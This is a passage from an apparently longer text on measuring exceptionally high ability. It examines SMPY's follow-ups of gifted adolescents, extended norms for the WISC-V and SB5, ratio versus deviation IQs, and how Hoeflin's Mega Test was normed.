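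They also argue that the top 1 per cent contains over a third of the whole range of ability, since it runs from an IQ of about 135 to over 200. This exaggerates how much most of its members differ from each other. On a normal curve with a standard deviation of 15, half of them have IQs between 135 and 139. IQs over 200 are ratio IQs or come from extrapolated tables.

### Ten years after the SAT

SMPY first tested the threshold claim directly in Benbow (1992), *Academic Achievement in Mathematics and Science*. Benbow compared the top and bottom quarters of a group of 1,996 students who had taken the SAT-M in grade 7 or 8 and were in the top 1 per cent in mathematical reasoning. Her data came from surveys sent five and ten years after the test.

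On a normal curve, the top quarter of the top 1 per cent have an average IQ of about 147 and the bottom quarter about 136. The threshold claim predicts that these 11 points make no difference to later achievement. If the correlation between ability and achievement is 0.5 at every level, the top quarter should be about 0.4 standard deviations ahead on a typical measure of achievement.

In Benbow and Lubinski's summary of the results, the top quarter did significantly better on 34 of 37 measures, including grades, science degrees and the selectivity of the college attended. The difference averaged 0.64 standard deviations. It was largest for later standardised tests, at 1.24, and between 0.27 and 0.65 for the other kinds of outcome. The predicted difference of about 0.4 falls inside that range, so these results fit a steady relationship much better than a threshold.

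For a yes-or-no outcome, a difference of 0.5 on the scale they used could mean, for example, that 50 per cent of the top quarter and 26 per cent of the bottom quarter achieve the outcome. Researchers often express such a gap as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, which gives 1 for the top quarter and 0.35 for the bottom quarter. The odds ratio is 1 / 0.35, or about 2.8.

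The size of the differences is better evidence than the fact that 34 of the 37 were significant. The two quarters had about 467 and 530 members, so a difference of only 0.13 standard deviations would have been significant. Many of the measures also overlap, since students who plan a scientific career take more science courses.

The top quarter was 79 per cent male and the bottom quarter 47 per cent, but the top quarter did better among both boys and girls, so the sex ratio does not explain the differences.

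An average difference of 0.64 between the top and bottom quarters implies a correlation of only about 0.25 in the whole group. A random person from the top quarter would do better than a random person from the bottom quarter on a typical measure about two times in three. The correlations with later achievement tests in mathematics and science were higher, averaging 0.40 for girls and 0.45 for boys.

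### Careers after twenty years and more

The next studies looked beyond college grades and followed the same generation into work. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, tracked 1,243 boys and 732 girls for twenty years to see whether SAT differences at 13 predicted doctorates, incomes, patents and tenure at the top 50 American universities. By age 33, the top quarter had significantly more patents, tenured posts at those universities, and doctorates in mathematics and science than the bottom quarter.

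Lubinski and Benbow describe a similar comparison of more than 2,300 people in the top 1 per cent, which used the sum of SAT-M and SAT-V scores as a measure of general ability. The outcomes were rare in the general population: a doctorate (under 2 per cent of people), a patent (1 per cent), a refereed publication in science or literature (under 1 per cent each) and an income in the top 5 per cent. The top quarter of the group was much more likely than the bottom quarter to achieve these outcomes, though the bottom quarter also did far better than the general population.

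The bottom quarter's success shows that being in the top 1 per cent is an advantage. This is consistent with the view that additional ability makes no difference above some threshold, but the differences in achievement between the quarters contradict it.

### The top 1 in 10,000

SMPY's third group had scored at least 700 on the SAT-M or 630 on the SAT-V before they turned 13. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006) surveyed 380 of them at about age 34 and compared them with 586 people who had been graduate students in 1992 at top American departments of mathematics, engineering and physical science. The SMPY participants had qualified with a single test score, while the graduate students had got through years of selection by universities.

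About 52 per cent of the SAT group had earned doctorates, compared with 78 per cent of the former graduate students, who were already working towards one when the study began. The two groups were about equally likely to have tenure-track posts at the top 50 universities. Twenty-seven per cent of the former graduate students held patents, compared with 15 per cent of the SAT group and 19 per cent of those in the SAT group who had qualified on the SAT-M.

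The researchers also counted everyone who had a medical degree, an income of at least $100,000 or a tenure-track post at a top-50 university. The SAT group led by 43 per cent to 30 per cent. But this measure favours the SAT group, because students already taking doctorates in engineering or physics were unlikely to get medical degrees. It is safer to say that the two groups did about equally well, which is still remarkable for one test taken at 12.

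Duke's talent search provided a second group chosen by the same standard. Lubinski and Benbow give the results for both groups after about three decades:

| Accomplishment | Duke (259 people) | SMPY (320 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 37% | 44% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| At least one refereed publication | 39% | 24% |
| At least one patent | 9% | 15% |

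The 44 per cent doctorate rate is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 52 per cent, since both come from the same SMPY group. If the 320 people were among the 380, nearly all of the other 60 would have to hold doctorates for both figures to be right. The lower figure is the more cautious one to use.

Among the 1,975 people in SMPY's first two groups, who were in the top 1 per cent, about 26 per cent earned doctorates. The odds of earning a doctorate were about 2.2 or 3 times as high for the top 1 in 10,000, depending on which estimate of that group's doctorate rate is used. The first two groups took the SAT in the 1970s and the top 1 in 10,000 took it in the early 1980s, so part of this difference may come from changes in American universities.

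The Duke and SMPY groups also differ by more than chance would explain. Their publication rates are 15 percentage points apart, with standard errors of two or three points each, although both groups met the same SAT cut-offs. Either something other than ability had a large effect on who published, or the researchers found one group's publications more easily.

### Forty years on

Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females*, followed up the first two groups about four decades after they took the SAT. The 1,037 men and 613 women had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles, and held 681 patents. They had also received $358 million in grants, though a grant is money spent on research rather than a result of it.

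Totals like these are a poor guide to a typical member's output, because a few people can produce most of the articles or patents. Of the 1,650 members, 4.1 per cent (about 68) had tenure at a major research university, 2.3 per cent (about 38) were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4 per cent (about 40) were attorneys at major firms or organisations.

Tenure rates are rather weak evidence that the very highest scores matter. In SMPY's top 1 in 10,000, 7.5 per cent had tenure, and at a younger age than the top 1 per cent, which suggests an advantage for the higher scorers. But in Duke's top 1 in 10,000, only 4.3 per cent had tenure, hardly more than in the top 1 per cent.

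Even in the top 1 in 10,000, most people had no doctorate, and at least 85 per cent had no patent. A school that used a score of 700 at age 12 to predict scientific eminence would nearly always be wrong, but it would be right much more often than if it chose children at random. The improvement over chance is what matters for planning a talent search.

### Different abilities, different careers

The level of people's scores is a better predictor of how much they achieve than of the field they succeed in, for which the balance between their abilities matters. SMPY researchers tracked 2,409 people in the top 1 per cent for over 25 years. Those with higher combined mathematical and verbal scores accomplished more in general. Those relatively stronger in mathematics tended to succeed in science and technology, and those relatively stronger in verbal reasoning tended to succeed in the humanities.

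Spatial ability adds to what SAT scores predict. In the late 1970s, 563 children from the talent search, who had taken the SAT by age 13, also took spatial tests designed for high school seniors. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Lubinski and Benbow report that the SAT scores explained 10.5 per cent of the variance between four kinds of creative work: publications in the arts, humanities, law and social sciences; publications in biology and medicine; publications in science and engineering; and patents. Adding the spatial score raised this to 18 per cent. Other factors, including their interests, therefore mostly determined these people's fields.

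A ceiling can hide these profiles. If the same children had taken the tests at 17 or 18, nearly all would have scored near the maximum on every part. Each student would have appeared equally good at everything, and a counsellor might have told them that any career would suit them equally well.

### Objections to the evidence

These children's families had heard of the talent search and decided to enter, so they were probably more ambitious than other families with equally able children. Comparisons with the general population therefore overstate the effect of ability. This is a smaller problem for the comparisons between quarters, because the children in both quarters entered through the same search.

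People who have done badly may be less likely to answer a survey. Over 80 per cent of the ablest group answered the 2003–2004 survey. If 20 per cent didn't answer and none of those people had a doctorate, the group's doctorate rate would fall from 52 to 42 per cent, which is still more than twenty times the rate in the general population.

The studies also have no control group of equally high scorers whom SMPY never tested, so they can't show whether the talent search itself helped anyone. They can still test the threshold claim by using the bottom quarter as a control for the top quarter.

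A more serious objection is that the top quarter may have succeeded partly because it got more educational help. Talent searches invited children who reached the average score of college-bound seniors to summer courses, where they typically covered a full high school course in three weeks. The top quarter was more likely to qualify. Lubinski and Benbow can't easily dismiss this objection, because they also argue that enough educational help improves the chance of an exceptional career.

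Older studies offer a partial check. Lubinski and colleagues list the share of people in the top 1 per cent who earned doctorates in three studies. Project Talent was a national survey of American high school students:

| Study | Began | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terman | 1920s | 27% | 4% |
| Project Talent | 1960 | 30% | 5% |
| SMPY's first two groups | 1970s | 28% | 24% |

The men earned doctorates at almost the same rate in each period, although there were no talent searches in the first two, so SMPY's help was probably not the main reason for its men's high rate. The women's rate is about five times as high in SMPY as in the earlier studies. Women in the 1920s and 1960s had fewer opportunities, and a high score couldn't make up for that. The table doesn't show whether help widened the gap between the quarters.

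Family advantage could also raise both SAT scores and later success. Educated parents can teach algebra at home and help with university applications. To fully explain a correlation of 0.25 between scores and outcomes, family background would need a correlation of about 0.5 with both, even within the top 1 per cent. That seems too strong for family background alone, but family and extra schooling together could account for a good part of the correlation. Comparing siblings with different scores would be a better test.

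Some of the outcomes also depend directly on test scores. American colleges use the SAT for admission and graduate schools use similar tests, so a child who is good at such tests has an easier route to a doctorate even if the tests measure nothing else of value. The largest difference Benbow found, by far, was on later standardised tests, which is consistent with some of this effect.

Patents and publications are a better check because they don't require passing a test, although a place at a good university helps. SMPY researchers therefore also compared people with the same level of degree from universities of similar standing, and Lubinski and Benbow report that the higher scorers still did better. This is fairly strong evidence, because lower scorers at the same universities probably had other strengths that helped them get in, which should narrow the gap in achievement.

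A final weakness is that nearly all the evidence comes from one research group. SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) lists five papers under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified", all with Lubinski or Benbow as authors. The papers share many participants, so they are closer to one large study than to five independent ones. The Duke group consisted of different people, but Lubinski and Benbow co-authored that study too. "Falsified" reasonably describes the claim that extra ability adds nothing, but not the weaker claim that other things matter more in a very able group.

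### Are the best children and the best adults different people?

Güllich and colleagues argue in a 2025 review in *Science* that the top young performers and the top adult performers in a field are mostly different people. The review covers fields that include sport, chess and academic work. Its findings and SMPY's can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other, because they concern different questions.

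Suppose early performance has a correlation of 0.5 with adult performance. A child in the top 1 per cent then has about a 13 per cent chance of being in the top 1 per cent as an adult, about 15 times the 0.9 per cent chance of any other child. Yet about 87 per cent of the adult top group come from outside the early one, because the other children are 99 times as numerous.

SMPY measures how many high-scoring children later succeed. Güllich and colleagues also measure how many successful adults were outstanding when young. Their findings are a problem for a university that wants to identify most of its future professors at age 12, but SMPY's are enough for one that wants to offer promising children a summer course.

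Researchers still disagree about why early and late success differ. Güllich and colleagues think that many young stars specialise early, which brings quick progress but may limit how far they go, while the best adults more often tried several disciplines first. SMPY's results are a poor test of this idea because a 12-year-old's SAT score measures how well the child reasons with little formal training in algebra, whereas a junior chess ranking measures the results of intensive practice. Training, or an early growth spurt in ability like Anna's in the previous section, could produce a high ranking in a child without much potential.

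### Meaningful scores without equal units

SMPY's results support using out-of-level scores to rank children. The top quarter later did better than the bottom quarter, which would not have happened if the extra range of the SAT had been only noise. The results do not show that the scale has equal units, meaning that the step from 500 to 600 may not represent the same difference in ability as the step from 600 to 700.

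Comparisons between quarters depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring every SAT-M score in SMPY would make the gaps at the top much larger, but each quarter would contain the same children, with the same careers. The comparisons therefore give equal support to any scale that keeps the same order.

Looking at outcomes score by score does not solve the problem. Suppose 5 per cent of children with a score of 500 later earn a patent, 10 per cent of those with 600 and 20 per cent of those with 700. Measured in percentage points, the second step is worth twice as much as the first. Measured as a ratio, the two steps are equal, since each doubles the chance. The data can't tell us which way of counting reflects ability. (Checks of AI scores against real-world results run into the same difficulty.)

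Lubinski and colleagues cite research in which job performance rises linearly with ability. This is good evidence against a threshold, but it shows that the ability scale has equal units only if the performance ratings have equal units and the true relationship is linear.

In 1869 Francis Galton examined the marks of Cambridge University's best mathematics students, who sat an examination lasting 44 hours over eight days. The gap between first and second place was often as large as the gap between second and fortieth. Galton asked experienced examiners whether marks were proportional to mathematical power. They said the marks were proportional for the lower places but did "not afford full justice to the highest". By their account, a mark near the top represented more mathematical power than a mark lower down, but they could not have learned how much more from the students' later careers.

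Researchers also can't use outcomes to check a scale beyond the scores people have earned. Lubinski and Benbow note that some children in the top 1 in 10,000 came so close to the SAT's maximum before age 13 that the test did not measure their full ability. A harder test might separate them, but researchers would have very few people to follow. SMPY's searches from 1980 to 1983 found the 320 people in the table at a level of 1 in 10,000. At 1 in a million, the same searches would have found about three.

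## Extended norms: scores beyond the published table

Extended norms are tables that give higher scaled scores to raw scores above the point where the published table reaches its maximum. A talent search has to give a child a harder test, but an examiner with extended norms only has to look up the child's existing raw scores in the new table.

Pearson published extended norms for the fourth edition of its children's intelligence test (the WISC-IV) in 2008 and for the fifth (the WISC-V) in 2019. The US National Association for Gifted Children had asked for the second set, which appeared five years after the test because Pearson first needed enough children who scored above the limit. Raiford and colleagues raised the highest subtest score from 19 to 28. Composite scores, which combine several subtests, can now reach 210, while the ordinary Full Scale IQ stops at 160.

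### Sixteen spare points at age six, none at sixteen

The two six-year-olds with 32 and 44 points on Similarities both get 19 under the ordinary table, but 20 and 28 under the extended one. The extended table adds less for older children, who need more of the 46 points to reach 19 and so have fewer left above it.

| Age | Points that earn a score of 19 | Points left above that | Highest extended score |
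|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years 0 months | 29–30 | 16 | 28 |
| 8 years 0 months | 34 | 12 | 28 |
| 11 years 0 months | 42 | 4 | 23 |
| 16 years 0 months | 46 | 0 | 19 |

The new table removes nearly all of the six-year-old's norm ceiling, but the 16-year-old has an item ceiling, so a perfect paper at that age still earns 19.

The highest possible Full Scale IQ also falls with age. A perfect score on all seven subtests gives an IQ of 206 for a child who has just turned six and 182 for one who has just turned 16. More than half of the older child's extra scaled points come from Digit Span, which involves repeating strings of numbers, and Coding, which involves copying symbols against the clock. The two verbal subtests together add only two points, so a 16-year-old whose great strength is verbal reasoning gains almost nothing.

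The steps between scores also get larger near the top. On Matrix Reasoning, a test of visual patterns, a 16-year-old with 31 of the 32 points gets a scaled score of 22. Getting all 32 raises it to 25, a difference of one standard deviation for one question.

Many gifted children run out of questions. In a 2026 *SAGE Open* paper on gifted identification, Gilman, Peters, Silverman and colleagues cite a study of 104 children who took the previous edition. An examiner normally stops a subtest after a set number of failures in a row. In the study, 43 per cent of the children reached the last question on four or more subtests without failing that many in a row.

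### The evidence from 108 gifted children

Raiford and colleagues built the tables from the WISC-V norm group of 2,200 and from 108 highly gifted children whom NAGC psychologists had tested. The gifted children were 9.6 years old on average. With the extended norms, their average Full Scale IQ rose from 134.9 to 136.3, and the highest from 156 to 162. About 43 per cent of them scored higher, by about three points on average.

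Scores based on fewer subtests increased more. The highest Verbal Comprehension score, which combines only two subtests, rose from 155 to 180. A child can easily score far above 19 on one or two subtests, but very few do so on all seven.

Raiford and colleagues took the larger spread of scores as a sign that the new tables distinguish better between highly gifted children. But a wider spread is weak evidence by itself, since any table with more scores at the top would produce one. A retest or a comparison with a harder test of the same skills would have been better evidence. Their report mentions only that experts from the NAGC found the children's scores "as expected".

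Three of the five people who wrote the report worked at centres that assess gifted children. Barbara Gilman and Linda Silverman were at the Gifted Development Center, and Daniel Peters was at the Summit Center. They had met many more of these children than a test publisher normally does, so they were useful collaborators, but they also had an interest in tables that give gifted children higher scores. The average rose by only 1.4 points, which is some reassurance, since a table designed to please clients would probably have raised it more.

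### What an IQ of 180 can mean

On a normal curve, 1 person in 31,600 has an IQ of 160 or more, so the norm group of 2,200 would contain 0.07 such people on average. To expect ten, Pearson would have to test about 316,000 children. If each test took an hour, one examiner working 2,000 hours a year would need 158 years. Even then, the count would typically vary by about three in either direction by chance, and the ten children would be spread across 11 years of age.

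The subtests have the same problem. A scaled score of 19 is three standard deviations above average, so about three children in the norm group should reach it on each subtest. The nine scores above 19 are based on those few children, the 108 gifted children, and the assumption that scores this high still follow the normal curve. Under that assumption, one child in a billion would reach the top score of 28, which is six standard deviations above average.

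The United States has about 45 million children of the right age for the WISC-V. On a normal curve, one person in 20 million has a Full Scale IQ of 180 or higher, so only about two of these children should score that high. At 210, the top of the extended table, the expected rate is one person in 9 trillion, which is about eighty times the number of people who have ever lived. Nobody could check either rate by counting. The table lists the same percentile, "above 99.9", for every score from 160 to 210.

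A score of 180 is therefore poor evidence of how rare a child's ability is. It does show that the child earned more points than a child of the same age who scored 160, and for a six-year-old that can mean many more correct answers. A school choosing between two young children for an advanced class can reasonably use that difference.

The error ranges in the tables are also doubtful. The 95 per cent interval is 11 points wide both for a score of 160 (152 to 163) and for a score of 210 (200 to 211). Applying a reliability of 0.96, the average for ordinary children, at every level gives exactly these intervals. The true error at the top must be larger if one question can move a subtest score by a standard deviation.

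### One child with two IQs

Older books and case reports describe many more children with IQs above 170 than a normal distribution would produce. Most of those scores were ratio IQs, which do not correspond to fixed percentiles.

*Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities* (Ruf, 2003), a bulletin from the publisher of the Stanford-Binet, lists the results of four five-year-olds on the test's fifth edition (SB5). It reports a deviation IQ and an age equivalent, the age at which the child's performance would be average. Dividing the age equivalent by the child's actual age gives a ratio IQ from the same answers.

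| Child | Age | Age equivalent | Ratio IQ | Deviation IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph | 5 years 6 months | 9 years 2 months | 167 | 145 |
| Sally | 5 years 3 months | 8 years 3 months | 157 | 140 |
| Vanessa | 5 years 7 months | 8 years 5 months | 151 | 139 |
| Albert | 5 years 6 months | 7 years 8 months | 139 | 132 |

The gap is 7 points for Albert and 22 for Joseph. A parent who looked up Joseph's 167 on the normal curve would conclude that 1 in 250,000 people score that high, but his deviation IQ of 145 corresponds to 1 in 740.

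Terman had the same trouble on a larger scale. On a normal curve with a standard deviation of 16, as in later Stanford-Binet editions, one child among the 168,000 pupils he searched should have scored 170 or above, but 43 did. About half of them reached 170 only through his correction for older children, but the other 21 are still far too many.

A larger standard deviation doesn't solve the problem either, because no single normal curve fits both the number of children at 170 or above and the number at 140 or above. A standard deviation of about 20 would produce the 43 children at 170 or above, but it would also put about 3,800 pupils at 140 or above. Terman found 621, and he thought his search had missed no more than a fifth of the children who qualified.

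A quotient can rise far above 100 more easily than it can fall the same distance below, so the distribution of scores may have had a longer upper tail. If the logarithm of the quotient followed a normal curve that matched Terman's count at 140, there would be about two children at 170 or above. The norms may also have been too easy for these pupils. If the average pupil in the cities he searched scored 105, the expected number on the first curve would rise from one to four. Examiners may also have marked doubtful answers generously when they knew that a teacher had picked out the child as brilliant.

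Finally, there may really be more exceptional children than the curve predicts, as the psychologist H. B. Robinson thought (quoted in Silverman and Kearney's *Don't Throw Away the Old Binet*). Several of these causes probably operated together, and Terman's data can't separate them.

Deviation IQs can't show whether very high scorers are more common than the normal curve predicts, because publishers assign the scores to fit that curve. Based on their rank, the top 43 of 168,000 pupils would have deviation IQs of about 152 or more. If a publisher found that 43 in 168,000 children scored 170 or more on its test, it would conclude that its table was wrong and lower their scores.

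Estimates of rarity this far from average depend heavily on the assumed standard deviation. Terman's 1916 sample suggested that half of all children scored within 8 points of 100, which implies a standard deviation of about 12. With that standard deviation, Child E, a boy with a ratio IQ of 187, would be 1 in 9 trillion. According to an editor's note in Hollingworth's book, the larger 1937 sample showed half of children within about 11 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 16 and makes E 1 in 21 million. Hollingworth rated him as one in a million. She found twelve children at 180 or above in 23 years of occasional searching in and around New York.

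### Extended scores on the fifth Stanford-Binet

The SB5 has its own extended scale, the Extended IQ, which Roid (2003) introduced in *SB5 Interpretive Manual*. It runs up to 225, and examiners calculate it by hand. According to HMH's *Stanford-Binet Intelligence Scales*, the norm group was 4,800 people aged 2 to over 85. That is more than twice the size of the WISC-V group, but it covers a much wider range of ages and should still contain only 0.15 people above 160. On a normal curve, about 1 person in 25 quadrillion would have an IQ of 225 or higher.

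The scale can distinguish between very able people who earn more points than the ordinary maximum IQ requires. Without it, they would all have the same IQ. However, Ruf described it as experimental and told psychologists not to wait for someone to use it on. The norm group included a few people who had scored above 200 on an older Stanford-Binet, and none of them scored above 148 on the trial version of the SB5.

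Ruf also estimated that about 933 Americans of all ages would have IQs above 160. The curve she was using gives about 9,200 for the population at that time, so her figure seems to be ten times too low, and people who qualify for the extended scale are less rare than she estimated.

An extended scale for the total score can also exclude people whose subtest scores are at the maximum. Ruf describes Tyler, who was a day short of 18 and scored the maximum of 19 on six of the ten subtests. Lower scores on the other four brought his Full Scale IQ down to 146. The Extended IQ is for people above 150, so he didn't qualify, although he may well have performed above the level a 19 represents on those six subtests. The WISC-V method, which extends each subtest score before adding them up, suits someone like him better.

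The SB5 also has change-sensitive scores, which don't depend on how rare a performance is for the person's age. They come from the Rasch model and put people of all ages on one scale, where the average ten-year-old has 500. Joseph's 497 means that at five and a half he was working at almost the level of an average ten-year-old, which a teacher can use directly. These scores don't remove an item ceiling, because the scale still can't measure ability beyond the test's hardest questions.

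### The old Binet

Some psychologists preferred to go back to an older test, Form L-M, the third edition of the Stanford-Binet, from 1960, with new norms in 1972. Its IQ is a ratio IQ, slightly adjusted to keep the average near 100 and the standard deviation near 16 at each age. Very high scores are therefore much more common on it than on newer tests.

Silverman and Kearney argued in 1992 for keeping Form L-M. They had worked with more than 200 children who scored above 160 on it, some of whom had been in quite unsuitable classes before anyone discovered how able they were. One child scored 182 on Form L-M and 127 on the fourth edition. Silverman and Kearney argued that test makers had little interest in such children. They quoted Elizabeth Hagan, who helped write the fourth edition and explained that she left out questions only children in gifted classes could solve because too few people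 would ever need them. The fourth edition's norms above 148 were extrapolations, which its senior author had been very reluctant to publish.

They also liked that a child could reach the top of Form L-M with one or two outstanding skills, whereas a Wechsler score above 150 requires very high results on nearly everything. This feature of Form L-M helps in finding a child with a remarkable gift for language, but it is a disadvantage when the score is supposed to represent general ability.

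Silverman and Kearney admitted most of the objections to the test. It was highly verbal, its scoring relied on the examiner's judgment, and some of its questions were so dated that men in them earned $20 a week. Its norm sample was entirely white until 1972. They recommended it only as a supplement, for children who had already scored near the maximum on three or more subtests of a newer test.

Their explanation of the score differences is weaker. They thought publishers had pushed down the scores of the highly gifted to fit the normal curve, and pointed out that 160 on the 1960 norms corresponded to only about 129 on the Wechsler test of 1991. Average scores had shifted by only 8 or 9 points in that time. Ruf gives a simpler explanation, that the two tests report different kinds of score, which agree near 100 and diverge above it, as they did for Joseph. In the SB5's conversion table, 100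 on Form L-M corresponds to 96–100 and 145 corresponds to 122–133.

Even the order of the scores differs between the tests. Ruf lists 19 gifted children and young adults who had taken both. They averaged 154 on Form L-M and 128 on the SB5, and the correlation between their scores was only about 0.48. One person scored 181 on Form L-M and 126 on the SB5, while another scored 138 and 142. A change of scale can't produce this reversal. The two tests have different content, and the group's narrow range of ability would also lower the correlation.

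Form L-M also has a lower ceiling than its scores suggest. Its high IQs come largely from dividing mental age by a young child's actual age, and its hardest questions are not especially hard. Silverman and Kearney describe a nine-year-old who missed only two questions on the whole test and scored "229+". Two children of that age who missed almost no questions could differ greatly in ability and still get almost the same score. Ruf reports that very few psychologists found the test useful for bright children over ten.

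Form L-M is a very poor measure of rarity. The Gifted Development Center calculated that fewer than six of Colorado's 575,000 schoolchildren should have IQs above 168. In ten years, this one centre in Denver had found over 115, including 23 who scored above 180 on Form L-M. New pupils would have roughly doubled the number of children over that time, and some families may have come from other states, but the type of score explains most of a mismatch this large.

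It nevertheless stayed in use long after its successor appeared. Hoagies' Gifted Education Page listed a dozen practitioners, along with the Los Angeles school district, who considered its use accepted practice when the 1991 Wechsler test was current. According to an appendix to a later book, *What We Have Learned About Gifted Children*, the publisher allows psychologists to use it to test abstract verbal ability, especially in exceptionally gifted children. The SB5's age equivalents now offer much of the same information with more recent norms.

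### Which score should count?

For schools, the choice of composite score often matters more than the extended norms. Gilman and colleagues examined the WISC-V results of 390 children from seven American centres that specialise in gifted children. The children averaged 132 for verbal comprehension, 106 for processing speed and 127 for Full Scale IQ. One child scored 150 for verbal comprehension and 66 for processing speed, with a Full Scale IQ of 117, which would be too low for most gifted programmes.

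One proposal is that schools stop requiring the Full Scale IQ. A child would qualify with a high enough result on any one of six broad scores, some of which leave out memory and speed, and examiners would use the extended norms wherever they apply. This could help a child who scores 150 on one ability and 66 on another, because the average describes neither, and a child who writes slowly can still need harder books.

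Their statistical argument is less convincing, because large gaps between scores are normal. In 73 per cent of the group, at least two of the main scores were 23 or more points apart, which makes the Full Scale IQ uninterpretable by a rule they take from earlier authors. But if the five main scores had correlations of 0.5 with one another, the gap between an ordinary child's highest and lowest scores would average about 25 points, and just over half of all children would have a gap of at least 23. The centres also included only children who had done well on at least one broad score, and children selected this way tend to have lower scores elsewhere.

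The paper also does not provide an independent check on the extended norms. Gilman, Peters and Silverman worked on the norms too, and the parents of children with the highest subtest scores were invited to contribute to Pearson's study. The groups of 390 and 108 have the same average age and the same share of boys (71 per cent), so they probably include many of the same children.

A high score is also less rare when a child can qualify on the best of several. The curve predicts that about one child in 2,200 will score 150 or more on any given composite, but 16 children in the norm group reached that level on at least one. A child's best score is more likely to include good luck than a score chosen in advance. This matters little when a school only wants to know who needs harder work in one subject, but it is a serious problem when a programme uses the highest of six extended scores to decide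 that a child is one in a million.

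## Unsupervised tests for the one-in-a-million range

Ordinary norm groups contain almost nobody with an IQ above 160, so a few amateur test writers tried to attract very able people by publishing extremely hard questions and inviting readers to mail in their answers. They also founded clubs for the highest scorers. These high-range tests are unsupervised and usually have no time limit.

The best-known unsupervised test for this range is the Mega Test by Ronald Hoeflin, an American librarian and philosopher. In 1982 he founded the Mega Society for people at the one-in-a-million level, and *Omni*, a magazine of popular science and science fiction, printed his test in April 1985. Hoeflin used a standard deviation of 16, so one in a million is an IQ of 176 on his scale, compared with 171 on the Wechsler scale.

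### 48 questions and no time limit

Redvaldsen's *Do the Mega and Titan Tests Yield Accurate Results?* (2020), the main independent study of the test, lists 24 verbal analogies, 12 spatial problems, six number series and six other numerical problems. In one of the easier analogies, test-takers had to find the word that relates to a barrel as "cobbler" relates to a shoe. They could use reference books and a pocket calculator, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. The instructions suggested spending no more than a month on the test. Hoeflin later allowed only one attempt.

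The questions were hard enough that hardly any of the first 3,258 readers who sent in answers came near the maximum score. Their average was 15 and the best score was 45. However, it was difficult to convert a score of 45 into an IQ.

### From earlier scores to an IQ

Hoeflin had no norm group, so he asked readers to report their scores on other tests. *A Fourth Norming of the Mega Test* (1987) describes how he had used those scores up to then.

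For the first conversion table, he matched the average and spread of the Mega scores to those of the earlier IQs. This gave a straight line from an IQ of 122 for no correct answers to 184 for 48. Each question was worth about 1.3 points, and the average reader came out at 141.

For the second table, Hoeflin kept these values up to the one-in-a-thousand level and counted people above it. If a tenth as many readers reached some higher score, he called that score one in 10,000, and so on upwards. The third table followed another straight line, ending at an IQ of 190. He found this suspect, because only one person in a hundred million should have an IQ that high.

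The fourth method was more careful. For each of five earlier tests, he matched people's scores with Mega scores by rank, starting from the lowest. For example, nine people who had taken the California Test of Mental Maturity reported IQs of 132 or less. The nine lowest Mega scores in that group were 7 or less, so he matched 7 with 132. The matching Mega score for the same level was different on the other tests, as high as 13 on one of them, and he used the average, 7.4.

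The points formed nearly a straight line between 2 and 3.5 standard deviations above the general average. Above 3.5 they dipped, and Hoeflin replaced them with an extension of the line. For the very highest scores he went back to counting test-takers. About 90 had passed the one-in-30,000 level and nine the one-in-300,000 level, so about three should have reached one in a million. That put the one-in-a-million level at 45 correct answers, and he had to bend his line to fit it.

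Hoeflin's later norming tables for the Mega Test relied on the SAT, which he had left out of the fourth norming because he was unsure how its scores related to the general population. *The Fifth Norming of the Mega Test* credits a colleague, Keith Raniere, with finding better data. By 1998, according to *Excerpt from a Letter from Ron Hoeflin on Mega Test Renorming*, the norms were based on 222 reported SAT scores. Hoeflin had calculated the norms only up to 39 right answers, an IQ of 168, and extrapolated those above.

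The table shows how the figures for a score of 43 changed. The 1985 and 1989 figures come from Darryl Miyaguchi's website *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*, which collected data on these tests, and the 1986 figure comes from the newsletter of the Titan Society, another of Hoeflin's clubs.

| Year | Norms | Meaning of 43 right | One-in-a-million score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | *Omni* | rarer than 1 in a million | 42 |
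| 1986 | Titan Society | 1 in 100,000 | not given |
| 1987 | Fourth norming | IQ 172, 1 in 300,000 | 45 |
| 1989 | Sixth norming | IQ 177, 1 in a million | 43 |
| 1998 | Hoeflin's letter | less rare than 1 in a million | 46 |
| 2020 | Redvaldsen | IQ 165, about 1 in 41,000 | 46, 47 or 48 |

The 1998 entry is only a change Hoeflin was inclined to make. Every row is about the same 43 correct answers.

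### Who sent in answers

Redvaldsen's norms come from counting, like the top of Hoeflin's second table. He estimated from earlier scores that 15 right meant an IQ of 137, then assumed that the 1,566 readers above that point followed the normal curve for the whole population. About 1.04 per cent of people have an IQ of 137 or more, so 1,566 is the number expected among about 151,000 people. The highest IQ in a group that size should be about 170, which Redvaldsen gave to the reader with 45 right.

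Hoeflin had already seen the flaw in this method. The test was voluntary, and he thought more intelligent people were more likely to take it, though he saw no clear way to decide how much more likely. If the very ablest people were ten times as likely to take part as people with an IQ of 137, the top-scoring reader was in effect the best of 1.5 million, with an IQ of about 177. If they were busy with other things and only a tenth as likely to take part, the figure is about 161.

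The mix of test-takers also seems to have changed over time. Of the first 3,258 readers, 21 scored 40 or more. By May 1989, 47 of 3,920 people had done so, according to counts that Kevin Langdon, the writer of a rival test, took from Hoeflin's sixth norming report. If the later total includes the earlier one, 26 of the 662 newcomers reached 40, about six times the original rate. The newcomers may have been keener, come from high-IQ clubs, or seen some answers. Counting top scorers would therefore have given different norms in 1986 and 1989.

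### What the earlier scores can support

Nobody checked the scores that readers reported. Even honest people can bias them by reporting their best result. If a test has a standard error of five points, someone who takes it twice and reports the higher score gains nearly three points on average.

The norms also depend on which earlier tests one trusts. Hoeflin kept the Stanford-Binet but left out the Cattell test because its scores seemed out of line with the others. Redvaldsen kept the Cattell but dropped the Stanford-Binet because many of the reported scores were above the maximum for adults and probably came from childhood tests. The average earlier IQ was 135 in the Cattell group and 145 in the Stanford-Binet group, so this choice alone could move the norms by several points.

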